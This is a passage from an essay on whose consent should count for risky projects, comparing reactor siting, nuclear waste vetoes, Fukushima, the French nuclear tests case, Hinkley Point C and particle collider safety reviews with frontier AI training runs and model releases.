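The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would make these flexible zones available to all types of reactor. It would keep the preference for sparsely populated areas but allow reactors in denser ones if the benefits to society justified the risks. The existing criteria already make some allowance for economic and other factors, so this would be a change of degree. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around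 the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Weighing benefits to society against risks resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted vote, except that officials would estimate the benefits and risks, and the people living beside the reactor would not vote.

### Who can refuse

People near a proposed US reactor can ask to argue against it in a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's judges have long presumed that anyone living within about 50 miles has enough of an interest to take part, so these people don't have to prove a particular injury. They still have to raise a specific objection to the application. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that new rules, for cases announced from 3 December 2026, set strict deadlines for these hearings and usually put the most complex cases on an 18-month schedule.

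During the main period of reactor building, such hearings gave residents modest influence. *Can Collaboration Succeed in Siting a Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility* (2025), a review by researchers at Rutgers and Vanderbilt universities, describes environmental reports so long that they filled a library cart, and brief speaking slots for the public. Officials acted on some of what they heard, for example by changing their evacuation guidelines, but no community could veto a site.

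The law on nuclear waste comes closer to naming an affected public. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, as Congress amended it in 1987, defines an "affected unit of local government" as the one with jurisdiction over the site of a waste facility. The Secretary of Energy may choose to add neighboring local governments. A county does not qualify just because waste passes through it by rail. The act uses a broader test for Native American tribes. A tribe can count as affected if the facility would be on its reservation, or if it has treaty rights to use other land and the project could substantially harm those rights.

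Affected counties can get federal money to study a project and comment on it. A state can reject a repository, but Congress can override the rejection, as it did in 2002 after Nevada refused one at Yucca Mountain. The Rutgers and Vanderbilt review traces the weakness of the state's veto to the drafting of the act. In 1978 a federal review group had recommended "consultation and concurrence" with the states, but Congress changed this to "consultation and cooperation". Without a requirement for concurrence, a state may have to accept a project it opposes. In early 2025 the Department of Energy made a similar change when it renamed its "consent-based" programme for siting waste stores "collaboration-based".

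Sweden and Finland give host municipalities much more power. Under Sweden's Environmental Code, the national government can normally approve a nuclear facility only if the host municipality's council agrees. It can override the council for a waste store of exceptional national importance if no better site exists. Östhammar, a municipality north of Stockholm, held this veto over the repository for Sweden's used nuclear fuel. Its council voted 38 to 7 in favour of the repository in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022.

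In Finland, the host municipality has an absolute veto over a project, while neighbouring municipalities can only give an opinion. Eurajoki, on the west coast, voted 20 to 7 in January 2000 to accept the country's spent nuclear fuel repository. It already had a nuclear power plant, which provided jobs and made residents familiar with the industry, so its approval is weak evidence of how a town without that history would vote.

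These vetoes are real consent rights, but they follow municipal borders. A family just across the border may live closer to the repository than many residents whose council decides, and people in another country have no part in the veto.

### When officials consent for everyone else

Tuler and Webler (2021), who study decisions about nuclear waste, object in *A better way to store nuclear waste* that bills in the US Congress would have reduced consent to the agreement of elected state and local officials. They take their standard of consent from medicine and research ethics. People who consent should be free from coercion and manipulation, be able to refuse, and understand the risks and benefits well enough that the results won't surprise them. Anyone seeking their consent should get it before acting.

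Tuler and Webler doubt that local officials have a mandate for a single decision that could change a community for generations. Voters may have chosen a councillor for her views on schools and roads, long before anyone proposed a radioactive waste facility. In Texas, a company that wanted to build one claimed local consent based on a narrow vote about a bond issue, even though that vote was not about whether the county should have the facility.

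A local referendum would answer this objection, but, like a council vote, it would leave out the neighbours. Including them would require a wider boundary. Tuler and Webler point out that a waste site usually lies within several jurisdictions, such as a county, a state and sometimes tribal land, and they ask how their separate decisions could be combined into one. If every jurisdiction had a veto, any one could block the project. New Mexico legislators and the governor of Texas, for example, opposed waste stores proposed in their states. If only the host had a veto, the surrounding state would have to accept its choice.

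Councils have some advantages over a single referendum because they can hire experts, bargain over years and withdraw an offer if conditions change. Canada and the United Kingdom use a multi-step process and let communities pull out up to a certain point, such as the start of construction. This could suit frontier AI, since people learn more about a model at each stage of its development, though the right to pull out would have to end before an open-weights release.

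Money also complicates consent. Tuler and Webler accept that a host community should end up better off, but they warn that a desperate town may be unable to refuse an offer it would otherwise not want. A council vote taken under that pressure would formally count as consent but would not be truly voluntary.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. That evening the government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave. It widened the radius to 10 kilometres early the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening. In less than a day the evacuation circle had grown to about 44 times its original area, though much of it was sea. On 15 March the government told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors.

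Wind carried radioactive material to the north-west, where rain and snow brought it down, so the contamination did not form a circle around the plant. Some residents of Namie, a town near the plant, had fled to an inland district that turned out to be in the plume's path. Most of the village of Iitate lay more than 30 kilometres from the plant, outside both the evacuation zone and the zone where people were to stay indoors, yet it was heavily contaminated. The government did not designate Iitate for evacuation until 22 April. By then, the government was selecting places where people might receive 20 millisieverts or more in a year, instead of relying on distance alone. Most of Iitate stayed under evacuation orders until 2017.

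The United States drew a much wider line than Japan. As the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, points out, the US government urged its citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant, although its own rules leave evacuation at that distance to local authorities. Fukushima City, about 60 kilometres away, was inside the American line but outside all the Japanese ones, so Americans there were officially advised to leave while their Japanese neighbours were not.

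In the United States, the *Petition for Rulemaking to Improve Emergency Planning Regulations* (2012), from the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League and other groups, called for widening the 10-mile zone to 25 miles and the 50-mile zone for food and water to 100 miles. The regulations still use the smaller distances. The advice to Americans in Japan supports the petition less than it first appears to, because it rested partly on a mistaken fear that a pool of used fuel had lost its water. Evacuation itself is also dangerous. Dozens of patients from hospitals and care homes near Fukushima died during or soon after the move, so planners have good reason not to evacuate a larger area than necessary.

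That reason does not apply to deciding whom to consult, because consulting people unnecessarily does not kill anyone. An evacuation zone covers people who may have to leave within hours, but people who might lose their homes for six years also have a claim to be consulted, even if they would have weeks to pack. A rule based on the 10-mile zone would have given the people of Iitate no say. Neither would a host-town veto, because the plant is in two other towns, Okuma and Futaba.

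The shape of the plume is less of a problem for consent than it was for the evacuation. Before an accident, nobody knows which way the wind will blow, so people in every direction share the risk and a circle is a reasonable way to include them. But Fukushima calls the radius into question. Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, which includes everyone a decision might affect, would extend the radius at least as far as Iitate and probably much farther.

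### What makes a bounded public possible

A nuclear plant has a fixed site, so a badly chosen radius around it can be widened. A training run also has a location while it is under way, though a developer may spread it over several data centres. A released model has no such location because people can use it from almost anywhere.

Harm from a reactor also tends to decrease with distance, even if the weather distorts the pattern. The local burdens of an AI data centre decrease with distance too, but the dangers from a frontier model do not, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A circle around the data centre would therefore miss most of the people at risk from a training run or a release.

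Officials use a known worst case to decide how large the circle should be. US applicants must assume a substantial release of radioactive material. If several reactors on a site are interconnected, applicants must assume that all of them release it at once unless they can justify a smaller figure. These assumptions can be too mild, but a reactor's limited fuel puts some ceiling on the harm. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is only a minimum and sets no upper limit for either a training run or a release. Developers know more by release because they can test the finished model, but failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model has none.

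A reactor also needs a licence before it can operate, which gives objectors a deadline for making their case and an official who can act on their objections. The United States does not currently require a licence for frontier training runs or model releases, but a legislature could require licences for both.

Finally, a nuclear operator can compensate its host community, although the payments can change who lives there. The Rutgers and Vanderbilt review reports that low local taxes attracted some people to towns with reactors, so more people than expected lived near the plants. Officials then considered sharing the revenue across the state. An AI developer can pay a town for hosting a data centre used in training, and the town can vote on the project, as several towns did in 2026. But the developer cannot pay the people who might die in a pandemic that its model helped cause, either before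 a training run or before a release, because nobody knows who they would be.

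## Nations: French nuclear tests and Hinkley Point C

People who face a risk from another country usually depend on their own government to object. In 1973, the governments of Australia and New Zealand went to court to stop French nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 2013, Britain approved a nuclear power station at Hinkley Point without notifying neighbouring countries, and a campaign group complained. In both disputes, the state responsible for the risk had decided on its own that the danger to people elsewhere was too small to matter.

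### Australia and New Zealand against France

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, according to the International Court of Justice (1974). The main site was Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. During the tests France kept ships and aircraft out of danger zones around the site. Australia was far outside those zones, but the explosions spread radioactive material around the world, and the Australian government complained that some of it had fallen on Australia.

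On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the Court, which settles legal disputes between states. In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1973), the judges listed Australia's claims:

- Australia and its people had a right, "in common with other States", to be free from atmospheric tests by any country.
- Fallout on Australian territory "without Australia's consent" violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation.
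- Polluting the high seas and interfering with ships and aircraft there infringed the freedom of the seas.

The sovereignty claim comes close to a consent right for states. It does not depend on showing that anyone would fall ill. If a government may decide what lands on its territory, then another state wrongs it by depositing even harmless fallout there without its consent, much as a doctor wrongs a patient by giving a safe injection the patient has refused.

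France refused to take part in the case, arguing that the Court had no power to hear disputes about national defence. In a diplomatic note, it pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers had concluded, in their reports from 1967 to 1972, that the fallout did not endanger Australians' health. France added that if there was a legal limit on contamination, it was hard to see which rule set it.

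On 22 June 1973 the International Court of Justice voted 8 to 6 for an interim order, which protects a party's rights until the final judgment. The court told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. It found that the evidence did not rule out harm from the fallout and that such harm might be irreparable, but it did not find that the fallout had hurt anyone. New Zealand obtained a similar order, according to the court's overview of both cases, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*.

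The order protected only Australia's claim about fallout on its own soil, and the judges saw no need to protect the right that Australia claimed in common with every other state. Judge Jiménez de Aréchaga, who voted for the order, noted that the Court might still have to decide whether Australia had a right of its own or merely shared a general interest of the international community. Scientists can measure fallout in a particular country, but a training run in California deposits nothing on Australian soil, so a state that objected to a frontier training run would have trouble showing that it had a right of its own.

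Judge Ignacio-Pinto, who opposed the order, pointed out that France could also appeal to sovereignty because it was testing on its own territory. He doubted that Australia could take away its right to do so simply by objecting. Sovereignty alone cannot settle such a dispute, because each state wants control over what happens inside its borders and one explosion has effects inside both.

### Why the Court never ruled on consent

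France continued testing in the summers of 1973 and 1974. Australia told the Court that it had recorded fallout from these tests and called them a deliberate breach of the order.

In 1974, French leaders began to say publicly that testing would move underground. On 25 July the president told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975. Australia's attorney-general did not think the statements he had seen amounted to a firm promise.

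The International Court of Justice disagreed, holding in its judgment of 20 December 1974 that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, even if no other state replies. Australia's aim had been to end the tests, and France had now committed to ending them. The judges therefore found, by 9 votes to 6, that Australia's claim "no longer has any object", and the interim order lapsed. They never decided whether the tests were illegal or whether France had needed anyone's consent.

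It is unclear how much the lawsuit helped end the atmospheric tests. Judge Forster, who voted with the majority, regarded the move underground as a technical step that was due anyway. France kept testing underground, and when New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

Some of the people at risk had no part in the case. Fiji asked to join, but the judges postponed its request, which then lapsed along with the case. The people of French Polynesia lived much closer to the explosions than Australians did, but only states can bring cases to the Court, and France represented the Polynesians.

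Australia had also been more tolerant of its allies' tests. Judge Gros criticized it for having earlier approved of British and American atmospheric tests and taken part in some, according to a digest of the judgment by the American lawyer William Bishop. A government can accept a risk on its people's behalf as well as refuse one. In the 1950s, Britain carried out several of its tests in the Australian desert with the Australian government's agreement but without the consent of the Aboriginal people whose land it was.

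### Hinkley Point C and the meaning of "likely"

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty whose members are mostly European, gives neighbouring states a say before a project goes ahead. It covers nuclear power stations and other large projects that are likely to cause significant harm across a border. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The country planning the project notifies the countries it thinks the project may affect, no later than it informs its own public.
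2. Those countries reply, saying whether they want to take part.
3. If they do, they receive the environmental assessment, and their residents get an opportunity to comment equivalent to the one that the planning country gives its own residents.
4. The governments discuss the possible harm and how to reduce it.
5. The planning country takes the comments into account, makes its decision and sends it to the others.

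The other countries cannot refuse the project at any stage. They can also lose their chance to comment if the planning country decides that significant harm abroad is unlikely.

On 19 March 2013, Britain approved Hinkley Point C, a power station with two reactors on the Somerset coast. It had assessed the environmental effects and consulted people in Britain, but not abroad. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (An Taisce) v SSECC* (2014), the minister did not consider the project likely to have significant effects in another EU country. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the decision in the English courts and lost.

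Ireland is about 250 kilometres from Hinkley Point, three times the radius of the zone in which US planners prepare for contaminated food and water. Whether harm at that distance is "likely" depends on how the word is interpreted. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has a one in a million chance each year of an accident bad enough to contaminate Irish farmland. Over 60 years, the chance is about 1 in 17,000. People would not normally call that likely, but an Irish farmer could reasonably expect to be told about the risk.

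Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, complained to the committee that monitors compliance with the convention. The committee found in 2016 that Britain had not met its obligations, as the group reported in Phoblacht's *Britain’s failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016). An MP asked the government about the finding that May, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hinkley Point C Power Station* (2016).

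Irish officials told the Oireachtas (2018), Ireland's parliament, that Britain had repeated in a December 2016 letter that it had no duty to consult other countries. On the committee's recommendation, however, Britain asked in the same letter whether Ireland would find notification useful at that stage. The committee then urged Britain to consider pausing construction, according to a press report that The Consultation Institute republished as *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*. The headline overstates the committee's request, and work continued.

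Other members of the convention had to endorse the committee's recommendations, but did not do so at a meeting in Minsk in June 2017. BEIS, the British department in charge, relied on this when it wrote to the German government the following month. In BEIS's *Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations* (2017), an official maintained that Britain had not breached the convention, but offered Germany information about the project and 12 weeks to comment, more than four years after Britain had approved the power station.

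The members adopted a decision on Britain's compliance in Geneva in February 2019. Most decisions at that meeting passed by consensus, but this one went to a vote and passed with a three-quarters majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019). The decision came almost six years after the planning approval, and construction of Hinkley Point C continued.

A separate treaty, the Aarhus Convention, gives rights to members of the public as well as to governments. Its compliance committee adopted findings about Hinkley Point on 19 June 2017, as an Irish minister told the Oireachtas (2017). The committee concluded that the German public had not had a reasonable chance to take part. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* quotes the committee's view that authorities must consider how serious an accident would be "even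 if the risk of an accident is very small".

This test suits frontier AI much better than one based on likelihood alone, because the worst harms from AI may be both enormous and unlikely. It also makes the claim less dependent on a government's willingness to press it. Germans, for example, could complain about Hinkley Point whether or not their government wanted a dispute with Britain.

### Notification without a veto

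Britain did notify Ireland about its next large nuclear project, Sizewell C, on the east coast of England. It did so in July 2020, and Irish planning authorities then held a nationwide consultation, according to Louth County Council's *Transboundary Environmental Consultation Sizewell C nuclear power station, Suffolk, UK*. The dispute over Hinkley Point probably influenced Britain's decision to notify Ireland, since Sizewell is farther from Ireland than Hinkley Point is.

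Britain still made its own assessment of which countries the project might affect. In the Planning Inspectorate's *Regulation 32 Transboundary Screening*, officials first identified only the Netherlands and then, after changes to the application, no European country. Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C* reports that Britain approved Sizewell C in July 2022 and sent Ireland the decision. The Irish public could comment, but neither it nor the Irish government could block the project.

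Disputes over notification have continued. In 2023 the French nuclear regulator extended the life of Tricastin-1, an old reactor in southern France, without an environmental assessment involving other countries. The Espoo committee found in November 2025 that this broke the convention, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The convention's members were due to consider the finding in December 2026, more than three years after the regulator's decision.

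A similar procedure for AI would need to be faster. The Espoo Convention does not list training runs or model releases, and neither the United States nor China is a party to it. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level two days before releasing it. If both countries had agreed to a version for AI that kept the rule about telling other countries no later than the public at home, foreign governments might have had only those two days' notice. The 12 weeks that Britain gave Germany would be more useful. That is a short time for a nuclear project, but six times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in training.

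### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The Espoo procedure builds on an older rule that a state must not let activities on its territory seriously harm other states. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal applied this rule to a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged land across the border in Washington state. The tribunal held Canada responsible, but it required the injury to be serious and proven by clear and convincing evidence. Those conditions are much harder to meet for a catastrophe that has not happened than for a smelter that has already killed crops.

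The International Court of Justice took a more preventive approach in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested. The court held unanimously that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state breaches it by failing to take proper care, and harm alone does not prove a breach. Proper care includes regulating private companies and can include assessing risks beforehand and notifying and consulting other states. Scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions.

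The judges also described states' duties to protect the climate as *erga omnes*, or owed to the international community as a whole. Any state can therefore call on another to stop breaching them, even if it has not itself been injured, but only injured states can claim compensation for themselves. This gives new support to a right like the one Australia claimed in common with other states in 1973, which the judges at that time left unprotected.

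The opinion also addresses harm that builds up from many sources, and makes each country responsible for its own failures even though every country emits greenhouse gases. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government could not excuse lax rules by pointing out that other countries' developers were also taking risks. But officials can estimate a country's emissions in tonnes, whereas they have no comparable measure of how much a training run adds to the risk of catastrophe. An advisory opinion also isn't binding in itself, although courts and governments give it considerable weight.

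### Are states already obliged to regulate AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Druzin and colleagues base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It says that states should not delay preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm might be serious and irreversible. They also rely on the human right to life, which requires governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is but generally accept that the chance is above zero, so Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments have to act.

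The weakest step in Druzin and colleagues' argument is the one from a risk above zero to a legal duty. Many activities carry some conceivable risk of disaster, and a government could not regulate them all. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. Their argument would be stronger if it set a minimum standard of evidence. For cyberattacks, a developer's own finding that its model had reached a critical level might meet that standard, because its government could hardly claim that nobody had warned it. The evidence on extinction is much less direct.

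The climate opinion helps their case because it requires states to control private companies and take precautions when risks are uncertain. But it concerns the environment, and a cyberattack on a hospital can kill patients without harming the environment. A broader basis is the Court's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters. The judges held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. A court applying this rule to AI would have to ask what a government knew about a model before the harm occurred.

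Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about the duty to regulate, that duty does not require a state to obtain other countries' consent. The United States could license frontier training runs and require strict safeguards without asking any other country's permission. Foreign governments could complain if the safeguards were careless, but not just because they had not agreed to the risk.

They would also struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In January 1974 France withdrew from the treaty Australia had relied on, although the judges held that this did not prevent Australia from returning to the Court if France broke its promise. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has not accepted it either. Another state could therefore sue either country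 over AI only with that country's agreement or under a specific treaty.

The 1974 ruling on public promises may be more useful in practice. For example, a US president could publicly promise that no American company would release open weights for a model above a certain level of danger. If the president clearly meant to bind the country, other states could rely on that promise without negotiating a treaty. The White House Accord is probably not such a promise, because its commitments come from companies.

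### One hundred and ninety-three states, or two

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other interested groups can discuss AI, and scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All 193 UN members can take part, including those with no AI industry, so it is the nearest thing to a forum for every country at risk. But the dialogue has no power over training runs or releases, and it does not cover military AI. It reaches level 1 at most on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use, because governments don't have to act on the discussion.

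The United States and China announced their own dialogue on AI in September 2026. Two governments can reach an agreement more easily than 193, and these two have authority over many of the leading developers. However, they govern only about a fifth of the world's people. The other four-fifths would face much the same risk from a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, but would have no representative in the talks.

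An agreement between a few powers can still protect outsiders. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which reduced fallout for people in countries that had no part in the talks. France and China did not join, and both later carried out atmospheric tests. The treaty is a good precedent for limiting a danger but a poor one for obtaining consent, because the three powers chose which tests to give up and went on testing underground. The US and China could likewise agree to restrict the AI risks that worry them while leaving in place others that mainly threaten people elsewhere.

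### Should states hold the right?

States have the advantage of already existing, so nobody has to draw up a world electoral roll to consult them. Their governments have experts who can read a technical risk assessment, and they can also bargain. A country that objects to a model could restrict its sale, limit the developer's access to computer chips or offer to accept the same safeguards at home. In 1973, New Zealand put pressure on France outside the courtroom by sending a frigate with a cabinet minister on board to the test area, which an unorganised group of 5 million people at risk could not have done.

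A developer's home government can also enforce a refusal, because it can send inspectors to a data centre and order the company to stop, so it has much more power than a government abroad. But it may want the training run to go ahead for economic growth or military strength, as France wanted its weapons and Britain wanted its power station. A rule that let the home government decide which countries to notify would repeat the main weakness of the Espoo Convention.

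Giving every country a veto would remove that weakness but make approval very difficult. If 193 governments decided independently, and each had a 99% chance of agreeing to a training run, there would be about a 14% chance that all of them agreed. Some governments might also refuse in order to extract money or concessions, even if the risk did not trouble them.

Majority voting would avoid a deadlock, but states would have to decide how to weight the votes. With one vote per state, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would have the same power as India's 1.4 billion, so a Tuvaluan would have about 140,000 times the influence of an Indian. Weighting votes by population would nominally correct this, but it would give the Chinese government about a sixth of the world's votes, although its citizens have never been able to vote it out.

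Even an elected government may not represent the people most at risk, as the Polynesians and Aboriginal Australians found. It may also accept a dangerous release in return for early access to the model or investment in data centres. Tuler and Webler's worry about desperate towns also applies to poor countries.

Despite these problems, states are well placed to receive early warning, question a developer's evidence and negotiate limits on the most dangerous runs on their people's behalf. The case for treating a state's agreement as its people's consent is much weaker. Governments could strengthen it by holding a public consultation and a parliamentary vote before accepting a risk from abroad. People whose governments refused would need a right to object directly, as the Aarhus Convention gave Germans over Hinkley Point, and that right would have to extend to people in countries that have never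 joined such a treaty.

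## Risks to everyone from science: particle colliders and gene drives

Scientists have sometimes proposed work whose worst outcome would reach everyone, unlike fallout or a reactor accident, where governments can work out which countries lie downwind. A particle collider is the closest precedent for a frontier training run, because one laboratory runs one experiment that critics fear has a very small chance of destroying everything. A gene drive, which is a genetic change built to spread through a wild population, is the closest precedent for an open-weights release, because neither could be recalled once released.

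### Four physicists at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999, before its experiments began, Scientific American printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, asking whether the collider might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist, replied that it could not, but mentioned another possible danger, the strangelet. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that his comments brought a surge of media inquiries, although he had called a strangelet disaster "not plausible".

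A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists what would have to be true for one to destroy the Earth:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Small lumps of it can be stable with a negative electric charge, so that they attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive.
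3. Collisions at RHIC can produce such lumps.
4. A lump survives the impacts that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It fuses with nearby nuclei and grows, in a runaway reaction that eventually consumes the planet.

Physicists generally find the arguments against the first three convincing. If those three were true anyway, Kent thinks the last two would be plausible.

Brookhaven's director chose four physicists to assess the danger: Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, finished by the end of September, concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay the collider. The four were well qualified to judge the physics, but Busza led one of the teams waiting to use the machine, and nobody on the panel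 represented the public.

A second group, led by Alvaro de Rújula of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also judged RHIC safe. CERN was Brookhaven's rival and could have benefited from a delay there, so these physicists had no obvious reason to be lenient. But CERN was also planning its own heavy-ion collisions, and a warning about Brookhaven's would have raised questions about those too.

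### What the Moon's survival proves

Both groups relied partly on evidence from natural collisions. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one should have destroyed the Moon by now. The CERN group reasoned similarly about stars, using the rate at which astronomers see them explode.

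The physicists used these observations to set upper limits on the chance of catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The CERN group's main limit was 2 in 100 million. In a revised version of its paper, the Brookhaven group gave limits from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were about how strangelets form and behave.

The weakest limit comes from the most cautious assumptions, under which the Moon has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 ten-year runs of RHIC. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a killer strangelet, the expected number over the Moon's lifetime would be one, and the chance of getting none would be 1/e, or about 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high risk from RHIC but is weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000 per run.

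In the first version of their paper, the Brookhaven group described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised this, they removed the phrase and added that they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. The CERN group made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and a risk of 2 in 100 million per run would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

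As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the permission after the correction. If people had consented to the collider on the same basis, someone should have asked them again.

### One hundred and twenty expected deaths

Kent's main criticism takes one line of arithmetic. He multiplied the CERN group's limit by the world's population, which was then about 6 billion:

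2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120.

A risk at the CERN group's limit would be equivalent, on average, to 120 deaths. At the weakest Brookhaven limit, the figure would be 60,000. These are upper limits, and if current theory is right the true risk is exactly zero. Kent did not claim that RHIC would kill anyone. The CERN group had presented their limit as sufficient reassurance by itself, but Kent doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

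De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. Kent defends the multiplication on the grounds that standard risk analysis treats a gamble on an enormous loss as at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers expect to profit. Kent seems right. De Rújula could reasonably have said that the theoretical arguments made the true risk far smaller than the limit, but that would justify relying on those arguments rather than rejecting the multiplication.

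Kent then asked what limit would be low enough. Under British rules for nuclear waste, the risk of killing around five people could not exceed about 1 in a million per year. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 1 in a million billion. Counting future people lowers the limit further. If 10 billion people at a time lived for 100 years each over the next billion years, the Earth's destruction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, about 10 million times as many as it would end. The limit would then be about 10⁻²² per year.

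Kent considers several objections. One is that he ignores the benefits of the research. He accepts this in part, but replies that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible, and the laboratories had claimed the risk was negligible. Another objection is that such strict limits would stop many human activities. He answers that nobody had seriously tried to meet them. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, at most about 1 in 100 million per year. Kent replies that a natural risk people cannot avoid does not normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on them. This reply is decisive on the question of who should have a say, because nobody decides to send an asteroid and so nobody could have asked permission for it.

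The objection about benefits is stronger. People accept roads and medicines that cause some deaths, and they might accept a collider on the same terms. But somebody has to weigh the benefits against the risk, and at Brookhaven physicists and administrators did so for everyone. Leaders of the American atomic bomb project had made a similar judgment earlier. One of them, Arthur Compton, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have cancelled the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance of killing everyone would mean roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, thought Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

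Kent wanted general agreement on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. In his earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he suggested that one group should make the case for safety while another played devil's advocate. These measures would improve the evidence but wouldn't settle whose agreement counts. Kent thinks policy on catastrophe should follow the majority view, but he doesn't specify which people the majority should be drawn from. He adds that there had not been enough debate for anyone to know what most people think about future lives.

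### CERN's changing reasons

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in a 27-kilometre ring beneath the French-Swiss border. The main worry this time was black holes, and the laboratories' reasons for dismissing it changed over the years. In 1999 Wilczek argued that no accelerator of the time could make one, but advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts. A longer analysis in 2008 did not rely on evaporation alone, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

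CERN's official safety review that year, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), again relied on evidence from nature. Some cosmic rays hit the Earth, the Sun, white dwarfs and neutron stars with more energy than the LHC can produce, and these bodies still exist. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and CERN did not present them as independent. Two years later John Ellis, one of the five, told the magazine Physics World that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

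Ellis may have meant that the physics was never in doubt. A conclusion can be correct even if its supporters keep changing their argument for it, and the cosmic-ray argument does not depend on any one theory of how black holes form. But people outside the laboratory could not easily tell a safe experiment from one that its reviewers would have approved whether or not it was safe. They had no part in choosing the reviewers and could challenge the result only in court.

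### Why the lawsuits failed

In March 2008 Wagner, by then retired, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the LHC. The defendants included CERN, the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), on 26 September. She held that American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported.

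Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010. The appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), turned on standing, which is the right to bring a case to court. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the judges' reasoning. Someone who sues has to show three things:

- an injury, or at least a "credible threat of harm";
- a causal link between that injury and what the defendant did, as opposed to the independent action of someone outside the case;
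- a likelihood that winning the case would put the injury right.

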